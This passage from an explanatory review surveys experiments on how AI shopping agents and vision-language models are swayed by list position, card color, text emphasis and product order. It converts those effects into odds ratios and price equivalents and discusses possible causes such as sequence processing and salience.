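Position could also outweigh a difference in quality. Suppose two otherwise identical products are in the same column, one in the top row with a rating of 4.5 and one in the bottom row with a rating of 4.7. Claude Sonnet 4's rating coefficient is 4.913 per star, so the higher rating adds about 0.98 to the bottom product's score, while the top row adds 1.224 to the other's. These coefficients imply that Claude would favor the lower-rated product by about 56% to 44%. GPT-4.1 gives ratings more weight (8.3 per star), so it would favor the higher-rated one.

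### Lists, instructions and updates

To check whether position effects come from the way vision-language models read screenshots, Allouah and colleagues gave the models the same randomized products as a list of text records, with no images or page. The effects persisted. Among identical products, the fitted model predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first item in the list 30% of the time and the last item 4%. The figures for GPT-4.1 are 27% and 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to favor the third item, although that estimate comes from only 800 choices.

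An agent that never sees the layout can still respond to order, but a preference found in one format may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle columns in the screenshot and the first item in the list. Badges had much larger effects in the list than in the screenshot. In the list, an "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's selection rate from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model.

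The team then added the instruction "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the prompt. In the screenshot version, this lowered the top-row coefficient from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues describe the changes for Claude and GPT-4.1 as not statistically significant, but Claude's drop is about three times its standard error. The drop makes little practical difference, because in the example with eight identical products, each top-row product would still get more than 18% of Claude's choices.

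Telling the agents what to look for worked better. When the prompt also said that the user was price sensitive, the top-row coefficient fell to about 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and became slightly negative for Gemini. In the text list, GPT-4.1's preference for the first item almost disappeared. The agents gave price much more weight, so position affected their choices less.

The third check was unplanned. The team had started with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google replaced with the official release during the project. The preview slightly preferred the bottom row (a top-row coefficient of −0.071), while the release preferred the top row (0.586). Allouah and colleagues correctly call this an inversion, but the preview's preference was so small that the update mostly created a new one. Among identical products, the preview would choose each bottom-row item about 13%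 of the time and each top-row item 12%, while the release would choose them about 9% and 16% of the time.

A model's position preference can also change while its name stays the same. The team repeated the main experiment with the same prompt in late September 2025, less than two months after the first run. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, but the top-row coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659.

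All of these models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster from the same project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and reports that position effects still differed between models. Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing article that summarizes the newer results, says that GPT-5.1 least favored the position that GPT-4.1 most favored. If so, a seller who had optimized placement for GPT-4.1 would have ended up in the worst position for GPT-5.1.

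### Two products, one after the other

In Cherep and colleagues' shopping experiments with text-based agents, each of the two products had its own page in a separate browser tab, so "first" here means the product the agent viewed first rather than the one placed first on a screen. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models using ABxLab, their software for editing web pages before an agent receives them.

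The table shows the chance of choosing a product when the agent viewed it first, minus the chance when the agent viewed it second, in percentage points. The columns go from the least to the most closely matched pairs.

| Model | Roughly similar | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
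| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | −6.2 | −13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | −18.6 | −43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |

Since there were only two products, Gemini 2.5 Pro's −47.4 means it chose the first product about 26% of the time and the second about 74%. Each share is 24 points from an even split, so the figures in the table are twice as large as they would be if measured against a 50% baseline.

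Order mattered more when the products were more closely matched. With roughly similar products, four of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect. With equal ratings, 13 did, and the same 13 did when prices were equal too. The median size of the effect across all 17 models, regardless of direction, rose from 10 points with roughly similar products to 19 with equal ratings and 27 with equal ratings and prices.

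Twelve of those 13 models favored the product they had viewed second. The other, GPT-4.1 Nano, nearly always chose the first, and its choices showed no significant response to ratings, prices or nudges. Sellers usually don't know which model a customer's agent runs on, so they can't count on an advantage from being viewed second or from being in the top-left corner of a grid.

Cherep and colleagues also gave the roughly similar pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. Order shifted people's choices by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. This result isn't comparable to Gemini's 47 points because the people never saw the matched pairs. On the roughly similar pairs, most models had no significant order effect either.

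Another reason for caution about the human result is that participants responded weakly to everything, including higher ratings (5 points) and lower prices (9.4 points), and neither effect was significant. Some may have clicked through without much thought, which would shrink all the effects, including the effect of order. Cherep and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people choosing between two items favored the first by around 30%, and other studies in which people favored later items.

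### Agents that search before they choose

In the grid and tab experiments, the researchers decided what the agent would see. On a real shopping or travel site, a buyer scans a list, opens a few listings and then picks one. Position can affect which listings the buyer opens or which of those the buyer prefers.

In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu studied how a hotel's position in a list affects whether people open its page and whether they then book it. Sites usually put their best hotels at the top, so Ursu used data from an experiment in which Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order. People were more likely to open hotels near the top of the list, but once they had opened a hotel, its rank did not affect whether they booked it.

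In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) study the same two steps for AI agents. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Like people, they were less likely to open listings further down, but rank affected them less.

Unlike the people, the agents were least likely to open listings in the middle of the list. Wadi and Ma compare this to the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which language models use information in the middle of a long input less than information at the beginning or end. A hotel listed tenth out of 20 is usually better placed than the last one when a person is browsing, but it could be worse placed when an agent is.

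Position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for being in the middle in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma conclude that when people delegate search to agents, a listing's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement, and that how much position affects an agent depends on the agent's settings.

This is the best evidence so far on how agents shop when they can browse, but comparing agents with field data on people is less controlled than giving both the same task. Real shoppers spend their own money, have tastes the researchers can't see, and get tired of scrolling, which may explain some of the difference in how rank affects people and agents.

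### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The effect of order depends partly on what the agent can do before choosing. The grid experiment combines the two steps of a search into one, because the agent buys directly from the results page. Its closest human equivalent is therefore deciding which hotel to open, where Ursu also found that rank mattered. The tab experiment is closer to the second step, since both products were already open. Ursu found no effect of rank at that step, but many models showed a large order effect when products had equal ratings.

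The more options a person or agent opens, the less the order of those options can affect the choice. Suppose people open the first hotel on a list 20% of the time and the tenth 5% of the time, and book one in ten of the hotels they open, regardless of rank. The first hotel gets four times as many bookings as the tenth, entirely because more people open it. If an agent opens the first hotel 80% of the time and the tenth 60% of the time, and its bookings among opened hotels also don't depend on rank, the first hotel gets only a third more bookings.

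A model's size may matter as much as its age. When ratings and prices were equal, Cherep and colleagues found an order effect of 5 points for GPT-5, compared with 27 for GPT-5 Mini and 44 for GPT-5 Nano, which are smaller models from the same generation. The effect was also larger for smaller models in the GPT-4.1 family, at 14 points for the full model, 35 for Mini and 93 for Nano. But it was about as large for Gemini 2.5 Pro (47 points) as for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (51 points). A company that chooses a cheaper model may get an agent that is more sensitive to order, but paying more doesn't guarantee a less sensitive one.

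It is less clear whether reasoning effort reduces order effects. The results from Wadi and Ma suggest that it does, as do the small effects for GPT-5 and o3, which both reason before answering. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons, and it had one of the largest order effects. High reasoning effort also didn't prevent order effects in a more recent test of a different task. LechMazur (2026) asked models to judge which of two lightly edited versions of a story was better, then swapped the two and asked again. The median model reversed its verdict in 45% of the pairs for which it gave clear verdicts, compared with 66% for GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning effort.

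Some reversals would happen even without a position effect, because a model that doesn't distinguish between two stories may choose effectively at random each time. But random choice would produce reversals only half the time, so GPT-5.4's 66% must come at least partly from the order. Across all models, they chose the story shown first 63% of the time.

These findings may be compatible. An agent shopping for headphones can use extra reasoning to compare prices and ratings, but a model judging two nearly identical stories has little to compare, even with more reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying both reasoning effort and option similarity in the same experiment.

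Similarity between the options probably explains much of the variation by itself. The order effect increased when Cherep and colleagues matched products, and in *Visual Persuasion*, making two photos more alike had the side effect of making models depend more on their order. But the agent's preference for a position may be no stronger when options are similar, since the same shift in log-odds changes choices most when the options are tied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of 47 points between matched products corresponds to a shift of about 1.03 in log-odds on either side of an even split. If the agent would choose one product 95% of the time without an order effect, the same shift would give 98% when that product came second and 87% when it came first, a gap of only 11 points.

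*Fragile Preferences* (2025), which tested language models on hiring decisions and on colors for a child's room, concludes that order effects can distort a model's preferences as well as break ties. Distortion matters more to users, because breaking ties between equally good products affects sellers but does users little harm. The grid experiment supports this conclusion for shopping. Its listings differed in brand, price and rating, yet the effect of the top row on Claude Sonnet 4 was large enough to offset a quarter-star difference in rating.

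## Why would color or position affect a model at all?

The best-supported explanation for order effects is that language models process their input as a sequence. Color effects are harder to explain. In the most detailed experiment on colored text, emphasis explains the results better than the meanings people attach to colors do. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of emphasis and meaning in an agent that clicks or buys.

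### Four candidate causes

An agent might favor the orange Alder card because language models pick up color associations from human writing. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (Mukherjee, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of how well concepts go with 71 colors to people's ratings. The two sets of ratings correlated, even though the prompts contained only text. But a model can have these associations without acting on them.

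Salience is another possibility. The orange card may get more weight because it differs from the white cards around it, in which case any other striking color would work too.

The cause could also be legibility. A background color makes the text on it easier or harder to read, and a model may favor options it can read.

Finally, a model may give some places in its input more weight than others because it processes the input as a sequence. This could explain position effects but not color effects.

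These causes predict different results on the hotel page:

| Change to the test | Color meaning | Salience | Legibility | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder's card is an equally striking blue | Effect changes | Effect stays | Effect stays if the text is as readable | No color effect |
| Every card is orange except the Alder's | Other hotels gain or lose together | Alder gains | More readable hotels gain | No color effect |
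| The agent also receives the text separately | Effect stays | Effect stays | Effect disappears | No color effect |
| Two hotels swap places in a plain data list | No change | No change | No change | Choices change |

Several causes can operate at once, so a real result may fall between these predictions.

### An experiment with colored words

*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coloring a few words changes how vision-language models judge a text. The researchers generated 100 short sentences that mixed positive words such as "excellent" with negative ones such as "terrible", and turned each into an image.

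Each sentence had 37 versions. One was entirely black on white. The other 36 had either the positive or the negative words in one of six colors (red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta) at one of three intensities. Four open models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, labeled every image positive, neutral or negative.

The bias of a color condition $c$ is the average score in that condition minus the average score in black:

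$$B_c = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(s_{i,c} - s_{i,\text{black}}\right)$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score for sentence $i$ in condition $c$, which is +1 if the model labels the sentence positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The range is the highest bias minus the lowest.

| Model | Highest bias | Lowest bias | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 |
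| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Qwen2-VL's bias of +0.42 means at least 21 of its 100 labels changed, since a change from negative to positive counts as two steps. LLaVA-Mistral's labels hardly changed.

The range is the difference between the highest and lowest averages across 36 conditions, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical color. If each condition shifted a model's average by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.03, the expected range would still be about 0.13, close to LLaVA-Vicuna's. Random shifts of this size can't explain the results for Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2, where stronger colors also tended to have larger effects.

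The hues also differed in contrast with the page, because the researchers set intensity by RGB values and did not match perceived contrast. At the strongest setting, the blue (#000088) is a dark navy with a contrast ratio of about 15 to 1 against white. The ratio is about 4.6 to 1 for the green (#008800) and about 3.8 to 1 for the yellow (#888800), which looks more like olive. A difference in how a model responds to blue and green words could therefore come from lightness as well as hue.

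In longer text, position sometimes overrode color completely. Ide and colleagues generated 100 passages with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Mistral always gave the label that matched the second half, and their color ranges were zero, even though one of them had been the model most responsive to color in short sentences. IDEFICS2 usually followed the first half, but its color range rose to 0.78.

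### Color meaning or emphasis?

To explain their results, Ide and colleagues examined CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that matching images and texts have similar vectors. They scored images by how far their vectors lay along the direction from "bad" to "good". The images showed six words, including "good", "bad", "safe" and "dangerous", in hues from around the color wheel. The words tended to score higher in green and lower in blue.

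Green and blue positive words both pushed Qwen2-VL toward positive labels, and both colors were among those with the largest effects. The green result fits an explanation based on color meaning. But if blue made words seem worse, it should have weakened the positive words.

CLIP also seems a poor guide to these models. LLaVA-Vicuna uses CLIP to process images, yet color barely affected its labels, and Qwen2-VL uses a different image encoder. The researchers caution that CLIP is a diagnostic tool and may not show how every model works.

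Emphasis explains the direction of the shifts more simply. Coloring a word, whether positive or negative, makes it stand out from the black words around it, so the model may give it more weight. Qwen2-VL's highest bias came from coloring positive words and its lowest from coloring negative ones, as this explanation predicts.

Comparing the same hue on both kinds of words can separate the two explanations. Let $H$ be the effect of the hue's meaning and $E$ the effect of emphasis. If emphasis is equally strong for both kinds of words, coloring the positive words shifts the average by $H + E$, and coloring the negative words shifts it by $H - E$. This gives

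$$H = \frac{B_{\text{pos}} + B_{\text{neg}}}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E = \frac{B_{\text{pos}} - B_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

For example, if blue produced a bias of +0.42 on positive words and −0.38 on negative words, emphasis would account for 0.40 and the meaning of blue for only 0.02.

Color may affect the model through its meaning as well as through emphasis. Green and blue had the largest effects on positive words, and red had the largest effect on negative words. If color only made words stand out, the same hue should have had the largest effect on both. However, if several hues had nearly equal effects, chance could have decided their order.

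The web experiments give little evidence that the meanings people attach to colors strongly affect agents' choices. If they did, models that learn from similar human writing should roughly agree on which colors are good. The agents agreed only in part, since the most effective background was green for two of them and orange for a third.

### Does a word that stands out mislead a model?

Ide and colleagues also tested whether emphasis could lead a model to a wrong answer. They displayed 100 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, each with a short passage that contained the answer. In the main comparison, they made one word or phrase black and the rest of the text gray, varying the gray across six shades from almost black to almost white. The black text was either the correct answer or a decoy word from the passage with a similar meaning.

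Qwen2-VL's answers contained the decoy 4% of the time when the other text was almost black and 6% when it was faintest. The rate rose from 24% to 36% for IDEFICS2 and from 19% to 25% for LLaVA-Vicuna, and stayed between 24% and 27% for LLaVA-Mistral. Salience can't explain the starting rates, because a black word hardly stands out from almost-black text. It could explain only the increases, and Qwen2-VL's increase was two answers out of 100.

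The larger increases came from the other three models, which could barely do the task. They scored about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.75 for Qwen2-VL.

Making the correct answer black raised Qwen2-VL's score to 0.83, while a black decoy lowered it only to 0.74. Some of the gain probably came from black text being easier to read. The faintest gray has a contrast ratio of about 1.1 to 1 against white, so the black phrase may have been the only readable part of some passages.

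Emphasis affected Qwen2-VL much more when the model judged mixed sentences than when it looked for a fact. This makes sense if a small extra weight matters most when the evidence is balanced, as it is between two equal hotels.

### What can models see?

Models can easily detect a unique color when the prompt names the target. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked three small Google models whether an image contained a solid yellow square or cube. When every other object was blue, the models erred less than 5% of the time, even with 256 objects. When some objects shared the target's color and others its shape, error rates reached 40% to 50% in the harder versions, which is close to guessing. The 1,250 people who did the same task also found similar images difficult.

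These results show that an agent choosing a hotel could notice an orange card, but not that it would prefer the card, because it has no instruction to look for one. An older result gives less support to the salience explanation, since GPT-4o scored only 46% in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) on tests of spotting odd-one-out features such as color, orientation and size.

Most current vision-language models also receive the whole image at once, divided into small patches. The usual explanation of salience in people, that they look first and longer at what stands out, therefore doesn't transfer directly. An orange card might still change how much weight a model gives each patch.

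Most vision-language models can identify the color of text, but they are poor at recognizing bold and italics. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 250 images of text, with four multiple-choice questions per image about the text's typeface, size, style and color. Guessing would give a score of 25%. Thirteen models identified the color 89% to 100% of the time, while Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V did little better than chance. On style, which covers bold and italic, the best model scored 33.6%. Most answers to the style questions were "regular", whatever the text looked like.

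The researchers suggest this is because a model can tell the color of text from a single patch, but to recognize bold it has to compare the stroke thickness with what is normal for that typeface. If so, a red price may stand out to an agent while a bold one doesn't.

This also adds to the doubts about the web results for typefaces. Qwen3-VL-8B clicked much less on items in Arial or Helvetica in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, but it identified the typeface only 37% of the time in this test. A model can still respond to a feature it fails to name. Zhou and colleagues raised one model's accuracy on text size from 44% to 66% with 3,000 training examples, which suggests that its image encoder already captured some information about text size.

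### When words and colors compete

In the Stroop task, a classic psychology experiment, people see a color word printed in a different color, such as "RED" in blue ink, and have to name the ink color. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, paired ten color words with ten ink colors to make 100 images. In the 90 images where the word and ink didn't match, CLIP matched the image to the correct word 98% of the time but to the correct ink color only 20%.

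Color gained influence as the word became harder to read:

| Contrast between letters and background | CLIP follows the word | CLIP follows the color |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 12% |
| Medium | 83% | 17% |
| Low | 68% | 32% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

CLIP also chose the ink color about 78% of the time when the researchers scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a color. But when they used the invented word "zarp" and added it to the possible answers, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. It seems to pick whichever answer matches the text it can read, even if the text has nothing to do with color.

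This orderly shift from word to color may not apply to other models. With SigLIP-2, a newer image encoder, color won 67% of comparisons at low contrast. When the word was invisible, color won only 11%, and more than half of the comparisons were ties.

The wording of the question matters too. Across nine prompts, Qwen2-VL named the ink color 24% to 97% of the time, and it did best when asked for the color "of the letters". A user's wording could similarly change how much an agent responds to color, though the experiment involved no choices or actions.

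This suggests that on a hotel page, a readable name and price would usually matter more than the background color. Color would have more influence if the text were hard to read or gave the agent no reason to prefer one hotel over the other.

Agents seem to depend on readable text, since Yu and colleagues found that blurring cards reduced clicks but blurring only the photo rarely did. Ide and colleagues found that models' accuracy at reading single words rose sharply over a narrow range of contrast, and that this range depended on the model and the font size. A background color that makes text unreadable on one page could therefore leave it readable on another.

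Text color can affect a model's answers even when the model reads the text correctly. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions given as text and as images. It included only questions that the models had transcribed correctly, yet the color of the text still affected how consistent the answers were.

### Why order matters in text

A text-based agent receives the options as a sequence of tokens. Most language models process each token using information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In a list of eight hotels, information about the first hotel can therefore influence how the model processes the other seven, while information about the last can influence only how it processes what follows the list.

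*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this rule favors early tokens in transformers, the design behind most language models. The advantage builds up over a model's layers because later tokens draw on information that already includes the earlier ones. Many models also encode position in a way that favors nearby tokens, which helps items at the end of the list. Together, these tendencies could disadvantage items in the middle.

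The theory explains the direction of the bias better than its size. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), the earlier analysis implies that attention eventually collapses onto the first token. This doesn't happen in large modern models, whose layers also pass much of their input through unchanged.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was usually highest when that document came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when it was in the middle, and at worst was lower than with no documents at all.

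A model might have learned to expect the best search results at the top. To test this, the researchers shuffled the other documents and told the models that the order was random, but the pattern remained. This suggests that a learned expectation of sorted results is not the whole explanation, at least for finding facts.

### Do current models still neglect the middle?

For simple questions, the effect has become small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 20 documents and 500 questions in each language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and at most 6.8 points for the seven other models. Most models still did slightly better when the answer came near the beginning or end.

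In multiple-choice tests, the same researchers found that models did best when the correct answer came first. GPT-5.2's score varied by 2 to 8 points across positions in English, depending on the prompt, but by about 21 points in Chinese. When models reasoned at length before answering, position had almost no effect.

On harder tests, models can still do worse when the key material is in the middle of a long input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a math problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input. When worked solutions to other problems surrounded it, three of four newer models did about equally well in both places, even with 64,000 tokens of input. When unanswered problems surrounded it, all four scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have had trouble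 telling which problem to solve. When unrelated prose surrounded the problem in an 8,000-token input, position had almost no effect on the five older models in the study.

The effect of position also depends on the type of information. *MGAL* (2026) tested models on long documents and found that accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no loss in the middle when Claude looked up facts with unique identifiers, even with its context window 97.5% full. A short hotel list with names and prices is more like those facts than like a pile of long documents, so we shouldn't assume that agents overlook the middle of every list.

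These findings are compatible with the large position effects in some shopping experiments. When a question has a correct answer, the evidence for that answer can outweigh a model's preference for one position. Equal products give the model no such evidence, so position can have more influence on the choice.

### Order in a screenshot

Vision-language models also turn the patches of an image into a sequence of tokens, but the order of those tokens may not explain position effects in screenshots. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) found no sign that three small open models use this order to tell left from right. Instead, they relied on a position code inside the image encoder. Editing only this code produced most of the answers the models gave for a mirrored image.

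The experiment could not rule out an effect of row order. This is an important gap because all three models in the grid shopping experiment preferred the top row.

Vision-language models favor some positions in an image over others. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the open models it tested tended to describe the left of two side-by-side objects first. A model trained further on Arabic, which is read from right to left, did the same, so reading direction is probably not the main cause. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) found that two models could identify the relevant part of an image wherever it was, which suggests that position bias arises later, when the model interprets the image. None of these tests involved choosing a product.

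### What remains untested in acting agents

Order effects in plain data lists show that position can change a model's choice even when color and legibility play no part. They don't show how much of the effect comes from the transformer design and how much from what the model learned in training.

The permission-dialog results fit salience, but the agents could also have been following a learned convention if the styling, which Wang and colleagues don't specify, included a color that websites often give the main button. Their text-only check removed every visual cue from the second model's view, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

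The experiments covered here don't separate the effect of a color's meaning from the effect of how much it stands out. None of them showed acting agents colors that stood out equally, or one white card among colored ones. The blurred cards show that legibility affects clicks, but they don't show that colored backgrounds affect clicks by making the text easier or harder to read. Giving an agent the hotel text separately, along with the screenshot, would test this directly.

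## How large must an effect be to matter?

A rise of 10 percentage points in an option's choice rate can harm a user greatly or not at all. If the Alder and the Birch are equally good hotels, an agent that picks the Alder because its card is orange does no harm. If the Alder is worse, the agent has booked the worse hotel because of a color. The size of the shift alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the shift tends to be largest where the cue does the least harm.

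### Breaking ties and buying worse

Suppose the two hotels differ only in price, and every $10 added to the Alder's nightly price lowers the log-odds of booking it by 1. An orange card raises those log-odds by 0.51, about the average effect of background color in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

| Extra price of the Alder | Booked when white | Booked when orange | Average cost of the color per booking |
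|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 62% | $0.00 |
| $10 | 27% | 38% | $1.11 |
| $20 | 12% | 18% | $1.29 |
| $30 | 5% | 8% | $0.87 |
| $40 | 2% | 3% | $0.46 |

The color has the same effect on the log-odds in every row. When the two hotels are tied, it changes 12 bookings in 100, but nobody pays more. When the Alder costs $40 extra, the agent nearly always books the Birch, and the color changes about one booking in 100. The user loses most at price differences between these two, which are large enough to matter but too small for the agent to nearly always book the Birch.

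Some agents don't trade off attributes this smoothly. Cherep and colleagues found signs that many models compare options on one attribute at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro first favored the higher-rated product. When ratings were equal, it favored the cheaper one by 75 percentage points. The order of the products had a large effect (47 points) only when prices were equal too. For an agent like this, a cue mostly breaks ties, so the user loses little.

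GPT-4.1 Nano, by contrast, nearly always chose the first product, so its users rarely get the better product unless it comes first.

A cue that only breaks ties can still matter to sellers. When agents choose the orange hotel 62% of the time and an equally good rival 38% of the time, the orange hotel gets about two thirds more bookings. The rival could turn its own card orange, which would probably cancel the advantage.

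### Putting the results on one scale

An odds ratio is the odds of a choice with the cue divided by the odds without it. It allows a rough comparison between studies with different starting rates. The four agents tested by Yu and colleagues clicked the original item 30.5% of the time on average. An 11.7-point increase brings this to 42.2% and raises the odds from 0.44 to 0.73, a ratio of about 1.7. The position coefficients from Allouah and colleagues' shopping grid convert directly to odds ratios, and the top row's ratio for Claude Sonnet 4 is about 3.4.

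The last two columns show how each odds ratio would change the selection rate of an option that the agent would otherwise choose 50% or 2% of the time.

| Cue and agent | Odds ratio | From 50% | From 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 59% | 2.8% |
| Colored background, average of four agents | 1.7 | 62% | 3.3% |
| Viewed second instead of first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched products | 2.8 | 74% | 5.4% |
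| Top row instead of bottom, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | 77% | 6.5% |
| Excessive permission emphasized, GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 | 80% | 7.8% |
| Excessive permission emphasized, Qwen3.5-9B | 10.3 | 91% | 17.3% |
| Preselected groceries, six models without reasoning | 11.5 | 92% | 19.0% |

This table doesn't rank the cues, because the studies used different models, tasks and comparisons. A researcher can compare an orange card with a plain one, but can compare a position only with another position, because every option has to be somewhere on the page.

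Averaging can also understate a cue's strength. In Halimeh and colleagues' grocery store, counterbalancing produces a 50% baseline even if the agents strongly prefer one product in each pair. A rise to 92% means an odds ratio of 11.5 if the agents are indifferent without the cue, but about 48 if they choose one product nine times in ten. The color figure of 1.7 may likewise understate the effect on a typical page, because it averages over pages with different starting rates.

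### What is a position worth in money?

Odds ratios still don't say what a user loses. A price equivalent comes closer, because it expresses the strength of a cue as the price increase that would cancel it. In the shopping grid, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds $\beta_{\text{top}}$ to its score. Multiplying its price by $\lambda$ adds $\beta_p \ln \lambda$, which is negative when the price goes up. The two cancel when

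$$\beta_{\text{top}} + \beta_p \ln \lambda = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta_{\text{top}}/\beta_p}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top-row coefficient is 1.224 and the price coefficient is −1.623, so $\lambda = e^{1.224/1.623}$, or about 2.13. A seller in the top row could charge 113% more than it could in the bottom row and keep the same chance of a sale. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 but 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which responds less to position and more to price.

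The same formula can be applied to the later runs by Allouah and colleagues:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, August 2025 | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Standard, September 2025 | +105% | +97% | +40% |
| Ignore position | +80% | +75% | +23% |
| Ignore position; the user is price sensitive | +11% | +7% | −3% |

The last prompt makes such a large difference on this scale because it both weakens the effect of position and makes the agent give more weight to price. A user who cares about price can therefore limit the harm by telling the agent so, even if the agent still favors the top row.

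I would not take the doubling of price literally. Only about one listing in 100 had its price doubled, so the estimate mostly extrapolates from smaller changes. The fitted model also fails when the only difference between products is a small one in price, as it did with ratings. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was 1% cheaper, the model predicts that Claude would choose it about 13% of the time, but Claude chose it 99.5% of the time. If that listing was often in the bottom row, being in the top row was worth less than 1% of the price in that test.

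*A Cue's Hidden Price* directly measures how large a price difference a cue can offset, mostly using text descriptions of products. It raises the price of one of two matched products in steps from 0% to 26% and finds the increase at which the agent chooses that product half the time. With identical products, being listed first was worth 1.0% of the price for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro.

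These estimates are much lower than those from the grid, partly because price matters more when nothing else differs. With identical products, each 1% increase in price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds by about 1.1. In the grid of different brands, the same increase lowered GPT-4.1's log-odds by only about 0.016. Price equivalents from one setting therefore don't carry over to the other.

Price equivalents don't show which models are most susceptible to a cue either, because each one is the cue's effect divided by the agent's sensitivity to price. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Nova Micro still chose it 44% of the time. Its price equivalent for first place is huge mainly because it barely reacts to price.

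### A price test for color

Nobody seems to have measured what price change would have the same effect as a colored background. Estimates that borrow price sensitivities from the other experiments vary widely. A log-odds effect of 0.51 would be worth 26% to 37% of the price using the coefficients from the shopping grid, but only about half a percent using GPT-4o's sensitivity for identical products.

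The direct test is to make the colored option gradually worse until the agent stops favoring it. For example, researchers could show an agent a screenshot of two equal hotels, one on an orange card and one on a white card, and raise the orange hotel's price in small steps. If the agent chose the orange hotel 58% of the time at a 4% premium and 46% at 6%, it would choose the two equally often at a premium of about 5.3%, so the color would be worth about $7 on a $140 room. The researchers would also need to run the same price steps with two white cards to measure how strongly the agent responds to price alone.

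The choice rate at equal prices is a poor measure of how much a cue is worth in price terms. GPT-4o chose a product 99% of the time when its description had the extra sentence "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing", but a 2% price increase canceled that advantage. The two measures can also rank cues in the opposite order. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices but was worth 1.6% of the price, while "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", shown against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", won 72% but was worth 22%. An orange card could likewise win nearly every choice at equal prices and be worth almost nothing, or have a modest effect there and be worth a lot.

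Position could hide the effect of color in a screenshot, as it hid any effect of the optimized photo in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. Even at a 30% price difference, the model chose the first card 78% of the time. Since the more expensive card came first in half the runs, the model must have chosen it in at least 56% of those runs. (That card also had the optimized photo, which may have helped.)

One solution is to find the price difference at which an agent chooses each of two white cards half the time, and then color one of them. If no reasonable price difference produces an even split, the researchers need a different layout. They should also repeat the test with ratings in place of prices, since an agent might refuse to pay extra for an orange hotel but accept a lower-rated one.

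### Can following a cue be sensible?

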